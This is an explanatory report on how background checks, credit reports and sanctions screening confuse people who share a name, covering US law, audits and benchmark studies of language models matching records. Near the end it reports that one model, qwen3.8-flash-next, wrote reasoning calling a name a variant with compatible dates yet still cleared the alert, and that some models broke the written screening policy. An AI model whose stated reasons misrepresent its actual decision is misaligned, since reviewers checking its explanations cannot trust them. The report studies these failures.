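State attorneys general achieved more by demanding better identifiers than any of these federal cases did. More than thirty of them settled with Equifax, Experian and TransUnion in 2015. From July 2017, the three bureaus could include a public record on a credit report only if it had a name, an address and either a Social Security number or a date of birth, and they had to refresh it at least every 90 days. The bureaus removed the records that didn't qualify, and by April 2018 they had stopped reporting civil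 judgments and tax liens, leaving bankruptcies as the only public records on their reports. Many of the judgments and liens had been going onto people's credit reports without enough information to identify whose they were. The settlement doesn't bind other reporting agencies, which still include them.

### The 2021 opinion and its withdrawal

By 2021, courts and regulators had objected to name-only matching so often that the CFPB issued an advisory opinion stating that it violates section 607(b). The CFPB reasoned that the risk of error was high and easy to avoid, because an agency could always look for another identifier or leave the record out. If a source contained only names, the agency had to find more information elsewhere before using it. The opinion included no safe harbour for agencies that added one more identifier, and the CFPB warned that they might often need several.

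A second CFPB opinion, in July 2022, built on the first. Agencies may supply reports only for certain purposes, such as a job application by the person the report is about. The CFPB said that an agency matching on names alone had no reasonable basis for thinking it was reporting on that person, and that a disclaimer about possible false positives did not change this.

The CFPB withdrew both in May 2025, along with nearly all of its other guidance on the FCRA. *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update* (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026), written by three lawyers who practise in the field, reports that the bureau said it preferred to pursue problems case by case, and that one opinion survived. That opinion concerns facially false data, meaning entries that cannot be right, such as an account opened before its holder was born. It would not necessarily cover an agency that ignored a 27-year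 gap between birth dates, since each date could be correct for the person it belongs to.

In *Regulatory Rollback*, a podcast discussion for clients of the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (Gettings, Phan and colleagues, 2025), Dave Gettings said that agencies should not treat the withdrawal as permission to start name-only matching, which he said rarely happens anyway. He thought the practical effect was that consumer lawyers could no longer cite the opinion in court. Cindy Hanson was less sure, and expected judges to cite either the withdrawn guidance or its withdrawal, depending on which supported the result they wanted. The bureau also said it would keep reviewing the documents, so a later administration could bring some of them back.

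The claim that name-only matching is rare is hard to check. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, said in 2019 that some screening companies still relied on it. Neither the Center, which represents the people these companies report on, nor Gettings, who represents the companies, gave a count.

The consumer side argues that the duty comes from the statute, not from the opinion, and that courts had applied it to names long before 2021. The Al Shaikli complaint, for example, predates the opinion by more than a year and is based on section 607(b), the Cortez ruling and the trial court's decision in Ramirez. The argument looks right on the law. Cortez still binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, and courts elsewhere can follow it. State attorneys general can also enforce the FCRA directly, as Chris Willis, another of the Troutman lawyers, noted on the podcast.

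The loss to consumers is probably clearest where a company matches on name and date of birth. No appeals court has needed the CFPB's help to reject matching on names alone. But a plaintiff suing over a match on name and date of birth now has to rely on Smith v. LexisNexis, a close case that turned on one missing middle name, and can no longer cite a federal agency's statement that more identifiers may be necessary.

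### Does the FCRA reach AI tools?

The FCRA's duties apply to anyone who meets its definition of a consumer reporting agency, and the law does not mention software. *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, the complaint in the first prominent test, quotes the law's definitions. An agency is anyone who, for a fee, is regularly "assembling or evaluating" information on consumers to supply consumer reports to third parties. A consumer report is any communication by such an agency that bears on someone's character, general reputation, personal characteristics or way of living, among other things, and that someone uses or expects to use in deciding on credit, insurance or a job.

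Eightfold sells hiring software that scores applicants from 0 to 5 on how likely they are to succeed. Two job applicants in California, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the company in January 2026. They allege that Eightfold gathers social media profiles, location data and internet activity, combines this with a database covering more than a billion people, and sells the result to employers without giving applicants a chance to see or correct it. They don't need to prove that the scores were biased or wrong.

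The practice alleged in the complaint could lead to namesake errors, although the complaint's summary of its claims doesn't describe one. If a company does collect profiles from career sites and social media and attach them to applicants, it is matching records, and an applicant who can't see the profile can't tell the company that it belongs to someone else.

In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argued that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, and that the FCRA does not regulate this. In July it added that it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on August 4. She had not ruled when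 *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a survey by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, came out in September.

The two sides disagree about where the data comes from and about a legal test. Eightfold says its platform uses data that candidates share and customers provide. The applicants quote the company's marketing, which refers to public sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub. The source matters a good deal because an employer that only sorts the CVs it received has assembled very little.

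The legal dispute is over whether the company that supplies the software does the assembling, or its customer does. FTC staff sided with the software seller in a 1997 advisory letter about a program that let users compile and de-duplicate consumer reports. The CFPB took the other side in a footnote to a 2024 guidance circular on background dossiers and algorithmic scores in hiring, writing that a software company could be a reporting agency if the software itself assembled or evaluated information about a worker. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025. Epstein Becker Green notes that the withdrawal did not change the statute, and the applicants' complaint still quotes the circular.

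Overall, case law is better for the software company. Kuehn and colleagues cite two 2019 appeal rulings for the principle that the FCRA applies only if the supplier intended its information for a purpose the act covers. In the Second Circuit case, Kidd v. Thomson Reuters, a state employer searched the company's records database and found a theft conviction that did not belong to the applicant. She lost because Thomson Reuters had not meant the database for hiring and had told its customers so. In Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association, the Ninth Circuit held that a mortgage company that licensed underwriting software to lenders was not a reporting agency. Ninth Circuit rulings bind the judge in the Eightfold case. In December 2024 the CFPB proposed a rule that would have applied the FCRA when a customer actually used the information for a purpose the act covers, whatever the supplier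 intended, but it withdrew the proposal five months later.

Eightfold is in a weaker position than either of those defendants on one point, because it can hardly say that it did not expect employers to use its scores for hiring.

### When the employer does the searching

Cooley's *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users* (2024) stresses that the 2024 circular applied to reports that employers get from third parties. An employer or landlord who searches for a name online and reads the results has not supplied a report to anyone. Under the wording of the definition, that person is not a reporting agency, so section 607(b) does not apply, and neither do the rights to be notified, get a copy of the report and dispute it.

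This gap mattered less when a recruiter's own search meant ten minutes of reading. A recruiter can now ask a language model agent to research an applicant and receive something much like a commercial background report, possibly with a namesake's conviction in it. Whether the FCRA covers that report depends on the company behind the agent. The company charges a fee, and its servers collect and summarise the information for a third party, the recruiter. But a company offering a general-purpose assistant doesn't do this for the purpose of supplying consumer reports, which the FCRA's definition requires. The Kidd ruling would support a provider whose terms forbid using the agent for hiring decisions, but not one that advertises it for vetting candidates. The Eightfold complaint quotes a 2013 FTC warning that companies offering background screening for jobs have to obey the law whatever technology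 they use.

An applicant could therefore have full rights to dispute a paragraph about the wrong person, or no rights to dispute the same paragraph, depending on who ran the search and what the vendor's terms said. The applicant would have no way to know which. This seems to be the weakest point in the law as it applies to agents, and a ruling against Eightfold would not fix it.

State laws give applicants some further protection. In California, employers who collect public records on an applicant themselves, such as arrests and convictions, must give the applicant what they found, usually within seven days. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring, but being told this doesn't let applicants see what the AI wrote. An applicant might also sue for defamation, as several people have done over chatbot answers.

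Discrimination law is another possible basis for lawsuits. In Mobley v. Workday, a suit over software that ranks job applicants, a federal judge ruled in March 2026 that applicants can sue over age discrimination that results from a neutral rule. In June the same judge let Californian discrimination claims go ahead for jobs outside the state. Neither ruling concerns record matching, but someone will presumably argue that a neutral matching rule is discriminatory if it flags applicants named Maria Garcia far more often than most others.

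### Why court records don't give an error rate

Lawsuits are good evidence of the matching rule a company used. The descriptions of RealPage's and Sterling's matching are more specific than a typical sales brochure, and TransUnion had to explain its software to a jury. Lawsuits are also good evidence of harm to particular people, with dates and sums, such as Smith's six weeks without wages.

Lawsuits and enforcement actions provide very little information about how often the error happens. The 8,185 people in the Ramirez class were those to whom TransUnion sent a letter about an alert in a seven-month period, which in practice meant people who had asked for their own file. The figure is not a full count of TransUnion's false alerts because it leaves out anyone with an alert who never asked. The number of people TransUnion screened is also missing, so the error rate can't be calculated.

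Court cases don't show how common bad matches are. Most victims never reach a lawyer, which makes the problem look smaller than it is. Some don't know that there was a report, and others find a different flat and move on. Regulators and class action lawyers also choose the worst companies they can find, which makes the problem look larger, and the court files don't show which effect is stronger. Settlement sizes don't measure the problem either, since they depend on things like what the company can afford. The FTC, for example, suspended 94% of InfoTrack's penalty.

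Complaint totals also don't show how many people were mistaken for someone else. In 2020, companies responded to more than 191,000 complaints to the CFPB about incorrect information on credit and consumer reports, about 68% of all the complaints they answered about such reports. The 191,000 complaints cover every kind of error, and one person can file several.

The only accuracy rate in these cases came from a defendant, LexisNexis, which offered evidence that 99.8% of its background reports were accurate. Suppose this was a share of all reports, and that 5% of the reports contained a criminal record. Out of 100,000 reports, 200 would be wrong and 5,000 would contain a record. If all 200 errors were false matches, they would be among those 5,000, and 4% of the reports with a criminal record would show somebody else's record. The 5% is invented, but for any accuracy rate of this kind, the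 false matches must be divided by the number of reports with a record. The resulting share would be well above average for people named David Smith.

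## Audits of how often screening names the wrong person

To find an error rate, which lawsuits can't provide, researchers can run checks on people whose true records they already know. They usually use fingerprints to establish a person's true criminal record, because police take them at arrest and two people with the same name have different ones.

### Private background checks on people with criminal records

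In *The Problem with Criminal Records*, Lageson and Stewart (2024) compared three records for each of 101 people in New Jersey: the official state record, a background report from a consumer reporting agency, and a report from a "people search" website, a type of business that federal law leaves largely unregulated. Legal aid organisations had referred the participants, all of whom had at least one past criminal charge. Lageson and Stewart also interviewed them, partly because state records sometimes lack the outcome of a case.

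The study counted a charge as false if it appeared in a private report but not in the state record, and as missing if it appeared in the state record but not in the private report. Accurso's *Systemic Failures in Background Check Reporting Is Ruining Lives and Costing Billions* gives the numbers of charges, and the study's abstract gives the rates per person.

| | Reporting agency | People search website |
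|---|---|---|
| Official charges missing from the report | 672 of 1,323 (51%) | 1,065 of 1,323 (80%) |
| False charges, out of all charges on the reports | 472 of about 1,123 (42%) | 715 of about 973 (73%) |
| People with at least one missing charge | 90% | 92% |
| People with at least one false charge | 60% | 50% |

The agency's reports listed false charges for more people than the website's did, but a much smaller share of the charges the agency reported were false. People with false charges had about 14 each on average in the website's reports and about 8 in the agency's.

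One man's report contains a sixth of the agency's false charges. His state record showed two drug charges, from 1986 and 1991, and the agency added 78 more, including convictions for armed robbery and arson. He is probably the participant Stewart describes in Maryland Today's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out*. That participant had once used an alias similar to one used by a man with a very long record, and all of the other man's charges ended up on the participant's report. Because a single wrong link can produce dozens of false charges, the number of false charges is a poor guide to the number of people mixed up.

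Neither the abstract nor Stewart's interview gives the number of errors caused by a namesake. Stewart thinks that matching on names, aliases and birth dates is probably the main cause. But the researchers counted any charge missing from the state record as an error, and some of those charges have nothing to do with a namesake. One woman was charged with attempted murder after a minor collision with a police officer's car, and a judge dismissed the charge. The website listed 20 felony convictions for her, all apparently stemming from that case. A real charge from another state could also be counted as an error, because New Jersey's record might not include it. The 60% is best read as a rough upper limit on the share of participants whose agency report included a namesake's record.

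At least one case clearly involved a namesake. Accurso describes a participant who lost a job because a check returned another man's conviction for assaulting a police officer. The two men had the same name, the same birthday and three of the same last four digits in their Social Security numbers. Two strangers share at least three of those four digits about once in 270 pairs, so this match was about as strong as one on name, birth date and county, and most matching rules would have accepted it.

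The study sampled people who went to legal aid, and they may have worse trouble with their records than most. Everyone in the sample already had a criminal record, so the study can't show how often a check gives one to someone who has none, as happened to David Alan Smith.

*Multi-level Analyses of Accuracy and Error in Digital Criminal Record Data* (Lageson, 2022) covers a larger dataset of 178 people in Minnesota and New Jersey. Their official records held 4,874 events, and another 3,368 events appeared first in commercial databases or on websites. Lageson attributes the additional events mostly to mismatched and misunderstood bulk data, but doesn't separate the two causes. She counts events, which include arrests, so her totals aren't directly comparable with the charges in the New Jersey study.

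### Name checks against fingerprints in Florida

An older, much larger study did include people without records. From October 1998 to January 1999, Florida officials looked up 93,274 applicants for jobs and licences in the FBI's index of criminal records by name, sex, race and date of birth. Fingerprint searches then established who had a record. *Interstate Identification Index Name Check Efficacy* (1999), a report by SEARCH, a US consortium on criminal justice records, gives the results.

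Fingerprints showed that 10,673 applicants had a record, and the name check missed 1,252 of them, or 11.7%. About a third of those it missed weren't in the searchable index, mostly because it left out many older records. The other 82,601 applicants had no record, but the name check returned a possible match for 4,562 of them.

Those 4,562 people give three quite different error rates:

- 5.5% of the people without a record, or about 1 in 18
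- 4.9% of everyone screened, or about 1 in 20
- 33% of the 13,983 applicants for whom the name check found a possible match

The FBI processed 6.9 million fingerprint checks on applicants in 1997, and SEARCH estimated that name checks alone would have produced about 346,500 false matches among them. An applicant with a clean record should care how often screening wrongly matches people without records, and an employer looking at a possible match should care how often such matches are wrong.

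Florida's clerks then reviewed the 9,124 possible matches that the state's own fingerprint files had not already confirmed, and judged that 4,751 of them were not the applicant. They were right 95% of the time. The fingerprint search found no record for 4,452 of the people they ruled out, so only about 110 of the 4,562 false matches remained after their review. That is around 1 in 750 people without a record, down from 1 in 18 before the review. Some of the 110 may have been correct matches, since SEARCH assumed that fingerprint searches made no errors, but the systems of the time missed some true matches.

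The clerks also wrongly ruled out 230 people who did have records. This did little harm because the clerks' decision only affected how quickly the FBI processed the fingerprints, whereas no second check follows when a bank analyst clears a true sanctions alert.

In the 1998 fiscal year, police ran 126,741 name checks for public housing authorities and found 35,372 possible matches. The authorities had agreed to send fingerprints for every possible match, but they sent only 5,520 sets. Some prints may have arrived later, though SEARCH concluded that not all the authorities were following the procedure. Without fingerprints from the other applicants, nobody could tell how many of them had been matched to a stranger's record.

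### Credit reports

Credit reports have no equivalent of a fingerprint to check against, so the Federal Trade Commission used the dispute process. In its 2012 study, 1,001 people reviewed their reports from all three big bureaus with a trained helper. According to the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015), which restates the results, 262 people (26%) reported an error that could affect their credit score, and 206 (21%) got at least one report changed after disputing it. The second figure is the source of the statement that one in five people has an error on a credit report. For 52 people (5%), the correction raised their score enough to move them into a better risk category.

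Mismatching explains some of this, but the share is unknown because the 2012 study did not count mixed files. The FTC used that term in a 2004 report for credit files that contain more than one person's information. The nearest category is "not mine", the reason people gave for 35% of the loan and card accounts they disputed and 86% of the disputed debts in collection. Loan and card accounts made up close to half of the disputed items and debts in collection almost a third, so "not mine" must account for at least two-fifths of all disputes.

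The "not mine" label also covers identity theft, forgotten debts and mistakes by a lender. A year later, interviewers tried to contact the 78 people who had disputed a loan or card account as not theirs, and reached 51. Of these, 14 now thought the account was or might be theirs, and 5 thought it could belong to someone else at the same address. The interviewers did not ask about debts in collection because those entries often don't show where the debt came from, although "not mine" disputes were much more common among them. The FTC also notes that its study design can't separate the bureau's errors from the lender's.

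A namesake's account could still get into a person's file. Social Security numbers are often missing or mistyped, so the bureaus don't rely on them alone and will accept a record with a different number if the other details match closely enough. Those details often do match for a father and son with the same name and address.

Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies*, object to how people quote such figures. Their own 2011 study, funded by the credit reporting industry, mostly gives rates per report, while the FTC's headline rates are per person. If ten people check three reports each, and two people each find an error in one report, the rate is 20% per person but under 7% per report. In the FTC's data, correcting errors raised scores for 12% of people but only 6.6% of reports.

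Turner and colleagues are right that mixing the two rates makes comparisons meaningless. The FTC also has a good reason to prefer the rate per person, because lenders often combine all three reports and one bad report can be enough to affect a loan. The rate per person also seems more useful for namesake errors, since a job applicant whose name causes an error in one check will have the same problem in later checks.

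Only about 4% of the people invited took part in either study. The FTC recruited extra people with low scores to make up for their lower response rate, but it couldn't correct for people joining because they already suspected an error.

Incorrect information was the largest category of complaint to the CFPB about credit and consumer reports in each of at least five years up to 2020, though complaints are only an indication of how common errors are.

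### Are over 90% of sanctions alerts false?

*Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening* (2024), by researchers at Hana Bank in Seoul and Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences, repeats the common claim that over 90% of sanctions screening alerts are false. The paper gives this figure as background without naming a bank, a period or a number of alerts, so it is unclear who measured it, or whether anyone did. The researchers' own experiment used a demonstration program they had written, not a working bank's alerts.

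The claim is very likely true, because hardly any customers are on a sanctions list. In Florida, 11.4% of applicants had a record, and a third of the name check's possible matches were false. If only 1 in 100,000 customers were on a list, the same check would wrongly flag about 5,500 people for each true match.

Common screening rules also easily produce false alerts. The Hana Bank and Rotterdam researchers describe a typical Dutch scoring scheme in which the name counts for 70% of the score, and date and place of birth for 15% each. They give 70% as an example of a low alert threshold. A customer with exactly the same name as someone on the list would reach it even if the date and place of birth were wrong. The Dutch scheme adds nothing to the score for a wrong date of birth, whereas Fellegi and Sunter's method would count it against the match.

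Even if someone did measure the 90% figure, we could infer little from it about how many people the system stops. The invented bank's system caught all ten listed customers and raised about 10,000 false alerts, so 99.9% of its alerts were false. If it had wrongly flagged only 100 people, the share would still be 91%. The bank could truthfully report in both cases that over 90% of its alerts are false, even though it flagged about a hundred times as many innocent customers in the first case.

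The number of alerts can also be higher than the number of people flagged, because large banks screen payments as well as customers. A global bank handles more than 200,000 payments a day, according to the 2024 paper. A customer who sends money abroad every month might set off a dozen alerts a year, all from the same namesake. The share of false alerts is the same whether an analyst clears each one in a few minutes or the bank holds up the payment for days.

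### The rate nobody has measured

| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, Lageson and Stewart | People with at least one false charge on an agency's report | 101 people, all with a record |
| 42%, from Accurso's totals | False charges | About 1,123 charges on those reports |
| 21%, FTC | People who got any kind of error changed | 1,001 people with three credit reports each |
| 5.5%, SEARCH | People wrongly flagged, before review | 82,601 people without a record |
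| 33%, SEARCH | People wrongly flagged, before review | 13,983 people with a possible match |
| Over 90%, *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening* | False alerts, before review | An unstated number of alerts |

These figures aren't directly comparable because they differ in their denominators, in how many of the people had a true record to find, and in whether a person had already reviewed the match. They therefore don't show that sanctions screening is worse than criminal record checks, or that private agencies are ten times worse than the FBI was in 1998. Only the Florida figures measure false matches alone, and they describe a government index that private agencies can't search.

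A job applicant, or someone testing a language model agent, would most want to know the number of false matches per person screened, split by how common the person's name is. The Florida study comes closest. SEARCH split its false matches by sex and age, and found higher rates for men and for people aged 31 to 50, because those groups make up most of the FBI's index. It did not split them by how common the name was, although the data included every applicant's name and a table of surname counts would have been enough to do it.

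The false match rate could be far above the average for applicants with common names. If, for illustration, the tenth of applicants with the most common names accounted for 80% of the 4,562 false matches, the name check would have wrongly flagged about 39% of that group and about 1% of everyone else.

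## Experiments on matching records with language models

Audits are slow because someone has to establish each person's true record before counting errors. Researchers can avoid this by taking pairs of records that they already know to match or not, and asking a language model whether each pair matches. Four such experiments came out between September 2025 and November 2026. In all four, the researchers gave the model the records, so none of them shows how well an agent does when it has to find the records itself. The results depend at least as much on what the records contain as on which model reads them.

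### Names with nothing else to compare

In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) of the Federal Reserve Board tested eight language models against the fuzzy matching methods common in screening software. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's sanctions lists and compared each with four strings: an exact copy, an unrelated name or address, a variant that should count as the same, and a lookalike that should count as different. GPT-4o, which was not among the eight, wrote the variants and lookalikes, and Allen and Hatfield reviewed them. For example, "Mellat Ins. Co." should match "Mellat Insurance Company", but "Mellot Insurance Corp." should not.

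Each model and each fuzzy method scored all 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100, and Allen and Hatfield counted the errors at cut-offs of 80, 85, 90 and 95. On average, the four larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the true matches. The four smaller models produced 80% fewer false positives and found just as many true matches. A clean-up step had already made changes such as turning "ltd" into "limited", so the models' advantage doesn't come only from knowing common abbreviations. The fuzzy methods gave variants and lookalikes similar scores, whereas the models mostly scored variants close to 100 and lookalikes close to 0.

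No two organisations in the test share a name, so "match" is always the correct answer for identical strings. The 92% therefore measures how well a model tells "Havin Bank" from "Haven Banking Co." That skill would clear many of the alerts that fuzzy matching raises over similar spellings, but not an alert for a customer whose name is exactly the same as a listed person's. A model that compares only names would score that pair close to 100, just as the fuzzy method does.

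Allen and Hatfield propose a faster system that has the same gap. The larger models took about three minutes over 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took about seven milliseconds, so their system sends only uncertain pairs to a model. It treats pairs with a fuzzy score under 45 as non-matches, and identical pairs or those above 98 as matches. This cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy on their test. But if the system compared customers' names, it would match two different men named James Smith without sending the pair to a model.

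A bank would probably see a smaller improvement than Allen and Hatfield did. They left out people's names because OFAC's lists contain many phonetic spellings of them. They also chose ten countries whose main languages all use the Latin alphabet, while the most common original languages on OFAC's lists include Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi.

Comparing names alone is appropriate for some purposes. *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution* (Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil, 2026) describes a model that checks names during identity verification at Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports platform with over 250 million users. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, first to split Indian names into their parts and then to compare pairs such as "Kirtan Singh" and "SinghKirtan". The trained model was right on 99.02% of 50,000 real pairs, against 85.4% for GPT-4o, which was given only a few examples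 in its prompt. By calculation from the published figures, GPT-4o accepted about two in five non-matching pairs. Dream11 has since stopped reviewing unclear cases by hand.

The Dream11 model receives only two names, so a "yes" can only mean that they are versions of the same name. That may be enough when a customer has submitted a tax card and a bank record and the company wants to check that they agree, but it would be very weak evidence in a search of criminal records, where thousands of strangers may share the name.

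### Whole records

Smith and colleagues gave their models whole records, including dates, addresses and identity numbers where a record had them. The 755,540 pairs of records come from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. People account for 38% of the pairs, and the rest are mostly companies, ships and political posts. The researchers compared nine language models with OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher, which scored the two men in Pakistan at 0.98.

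They report the results mainly as F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of declared matches that are correct, with recall, the share of true matches that the system finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The rule-based matcher had a precision of 84.5%, a recall of 99.4% and an F1 of 91.3%. GPT-4o did best, with a precision of 98.8%, a recall of 99.1% and an F1 of 99.0%.

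An F1 of 91.3% is only modestly better than the 87.0% a program would score by answering "match" every time, since about 77% of the pairs are true matches.

A third of the pairs, 254,242 in all, come from automatic merges, so all of them are matches. The database has separate records that link a person to something else, such as a government post. When an analyst merges two records of the same minister, the software also merges the two records of the minister's post. Smith and colleagues write that these pairs raise every method's F1 uniformly, but they raise a weak matcher's F1 more. If every method accepted all of these pairs, F1 on the remaining ones would be about 86% for the rule and about 98% for GPT-4o. The gap between them would grow from under 8 points to over 12.

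F1 also leaves out the pairs that a system correctly keeps apart, which makes it a poor measure of namesake errors. The table shows how often each system matched two different entities and how often it missed a true match, calculated from the published error counts.

| System | F1 | Different entities wrongly matched | True matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Match" every time | 87.0% | 100% | 0% |
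| Rule-based matcher | 91.3% | 62% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 4% | 0.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar F1 scores, but Llama wrongly matched different entities more than ten times as often. Someone choosing a system by F1 alone could easily pick one that is very bad at telling apart people with the same name.

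The rule's 62% is consistent with OpenSanctions' very low cut-off. The models made fewer false matches, and Smith and colleagues found that most of the models' errors were missed matches of two kinds. In some, the two records gave the name in different scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic. In others, the model treated a small discrepancy, such as dates one day apart, as proof that the records described different people. The prompt probably encouraged the second kind of error, since it told the models to look for conflicts.

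Even GPT-4o's 4% false-match rate would matter a great deal at a bank, where nearly all alerts are false. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 11,846 real watchlist alerts from TikTok's payment service, of which only 156 (1.3%) were true matches. If GPT-4o made errors at the same rates on those alerts, it would find about 155 of the 156 but wrongly match about 450 other people, and its precision would fall from 98.8% to about 25%. A match there typically stops the person from opening an account. TikTok's alerts may be easier than the OpenSanctions pairs, so GPT-4o might do better than this, but the low share of true matches would still lower its precision.

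Smith and colleagues allowed the models only two answers, "same" or "different". The analysts who labelled the pairs could look up outside sources in unclear cases, but the models saw only the two records. Some of the labels may therefore depend on facts the models never had, and a correct guess on those pairs scored the same as a well-reasoned answer.

### Evidence too thin to decide

In *ProfileFoundry*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) ran a pilot test called MatchDesk, in which a model sees a customer's file and a possible match from a screening system. The model can answer that they match, that they don't, or that the case should go to someone else. The customers are synthetic people generated by the ProfileFoundry program, with families, addresses, jobs and dated life events, so Selvam and Ghosh know which records belong to the same person.

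Selvam and Ghosh built hard cases from pairs of records. Some pairs describe relatives who share a surname and an address. Others describe different people with the same name and city of birth, and seven pairs share a name and a full date of birth. When both records describe one person, one may date from before that person moved house, changed jobs or took a new name. To produce cases with thin evidence, Selvam and Ghosh shortened the person's history until the remaining details could not show whether the records matched. Four fixed rules then determined the correct answer for each pair.

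Each model judged the same 540 pairs. The table leaves out 120 easier pairs, on which all three models scored at least 96%.

| Case and answer | Pairs | gpt-5.4 | grok-4.3 | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different people, full evidence: correct | 120 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One person, full evidence: correct | 100 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Too little evidence: escalated, which is correct | 160 | 92.5% | 98% | 61% |
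| Too little evidence: declared a match | 160 | 7.5% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Incomplete but sufficient evidence: escalated anyway | 40 | 80% | 37.5% | 0% |

Kimi-K2.6 made no mistakes when the evidence was complete, but it declared a match in 61 of the 160 cases where the file didn't contain enough evidence to decide. Some of those matches may have been correct, since the two records could still describe the same person. On a test that used only complete records, Kimi-K2.6 would have scored the same as grok-4.3.

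The 40 pairs in the last row test for the opposite error, unnecessary escalation. Their histories are also incomplete but contain enough information to decide. Kimi-K2.6 decided all 40, grok-4.3 escalated 15, and gpt-5.4 escalated 32.

A model that escalates whenever a detail is missing will rarely make an unsupported match, but it will send reviewers many cases it could have settled. A model that ignores missing details will save reviewers time but match people on too little evidence. Either error rate is easy to reduce to zero if the other is ignored; for example, a system that escalated every case would make no unsupported matches.

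However, grok-4.3 made both errors less often than gpt-5.4, so the trade-off between them isn't fixed. Stricter instructions would probably make any of these models escalate more, in both easy and hard cases. To reduce both errors at once, a model has to be better at recognising which missing details matter.

The better model depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose a screening team has 1,000 cases with incomplete files, 200 of which contain too little information to decide. At the pilot's rates, Kimi-K2.6 would make about 76 unsupported matches and no unnecessary escalations. grok-4.3 would make about one unsupported match and escalate about 300 cases unnecessarily. grok-4.3 is the better choice if an unsupported match does more harm than about four unnecessary reviews. Refusing someone a job or freezing their account surely does more harm than that, though the employer or bank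 that pays for the reviews bears little of that harm.

Selvam and Ghosh call the study a pilot and warn against using it to rank models in general. The samples are small, and with 40 pairs an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 7%. All the records are in English, and each model judged each pair only once.

### Screening alerts under a written policy

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested whether language models could take over the first check on sanctions alerts, which junior analysts usually do. Huyut works at a bank in Turkey, where banks must keep their main computer systems in the country, so the study used open models that a bank can run itself. Huyut pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and statistical tests before running the models on the study's data.

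The watchlist had 7,103 entries for people on the UK and EU sanctions lists, all with a date of birth. Huyut screened 12,200 synthetic customers against it. Of these, 1,200 were listed people, with their names as a Turkish bank might record them, including Turkish spellings of Arabic names, changes of word order and typing errors. Half of the 1,200 also had a small error in the date of birth, such as a swapped day and month. The other 11,000 customers were not on the list. Some had a listed person's name but a birth date at least five years away from any on the list, and others had a listed person's date of birth and a similar-looking but different surname. The rest represented the general population and had common Turkish names or random combinations of names from the list.

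A fuzzy name search raised 5,823 alerts. For each one, the model received the customer's details, the list entry and a 291-word bank policy. Under the policy, it could clear an alert only if the date of birth conflicted with every date on the list entry, or if the name was a different name rather than another spelling of the same one. Small date errors didn't count as a conflict. If neither condition held, the model had to escalate the alert to a second reviewer.

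Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that cleared an alert if the dates conflicted under the policy and escalated it otherwise.

| System | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened | Listed people wrongly cleared, as registered | Listed people wrongly cleared, after removing faulty data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 24.4 | 1.8% | 0 of 1,097 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 16.9 | 1.9% | 21 of 1,097 |
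| qwen3.8-flash-next | 7.0 | 2.2% | 24 of 1,097 |
| gemma-4-31b | 0.6 | 1.5% | 17 of 1,097 |

The percentages count only listed people for whom the search had raised the right alert.

The models saved work because they could judge names. A date rule can't clear a customer who has the listed person's date of birth but a different surname, so it escalated 298 innocent customers, while gemma-4-31b escalated 7.

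A model passed the safety test if its miss rate for listed people was at most 2 percentage points above the rule's, even at the upper end of the margin of error. All three models passed. But the rule missed 1.8% of listed people when it should have missed none, because Huyut had not meant to give any listed customer a conflicting date. Huyut traced all of the rule's misses to one fault in the program that generated the customers. To make a small date error, the program sometimes changed one digit of the day, and if the result was 0 or above 28, it used the 18th instead. For someone born on the 30th, the 18th is a real conflict under the policy.

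The fault affected 21 customers. The rule cleared those who had alerts, as the policy required, and each was counted as a missed listed person. The models escalated nearly all of them, against the policy, and these escalations were counted as correct. With the 21 customers excluded, the rule misses nobody, and the models' miss rates could plausibly be as much as 2.5 to 3.2 points higher than the rule's, depending on the model. For all three models, this is above the 2-point limit, so the study doesn't show that any of them is as safe as the rule. Huyut published the results with and without these customers but did not rerun the models on corrected data.

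The models missed listed people for different reasons. In 18 of its 21 misses, deepseek-v4.1-flash called a small date error a conflict, although the policy told it not to. Smith and colleagues had seen the same mistake in their own test. In 11 of its 17 misses, gemma-4-31b treated a change of word order or a typing error as a different name. In 17 of 24 cases, qwen3.8-flash-next wrote that the name was a variant and the dates were compatible, but still cleared the alert, so checking its reasons alone would not have revealed the error.

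The models compared the dates correctly in about 98.4% of alerts. Ordinary software can compare two dates without errors, so Huyut suggests using a rule for the dates and a model only for the names.

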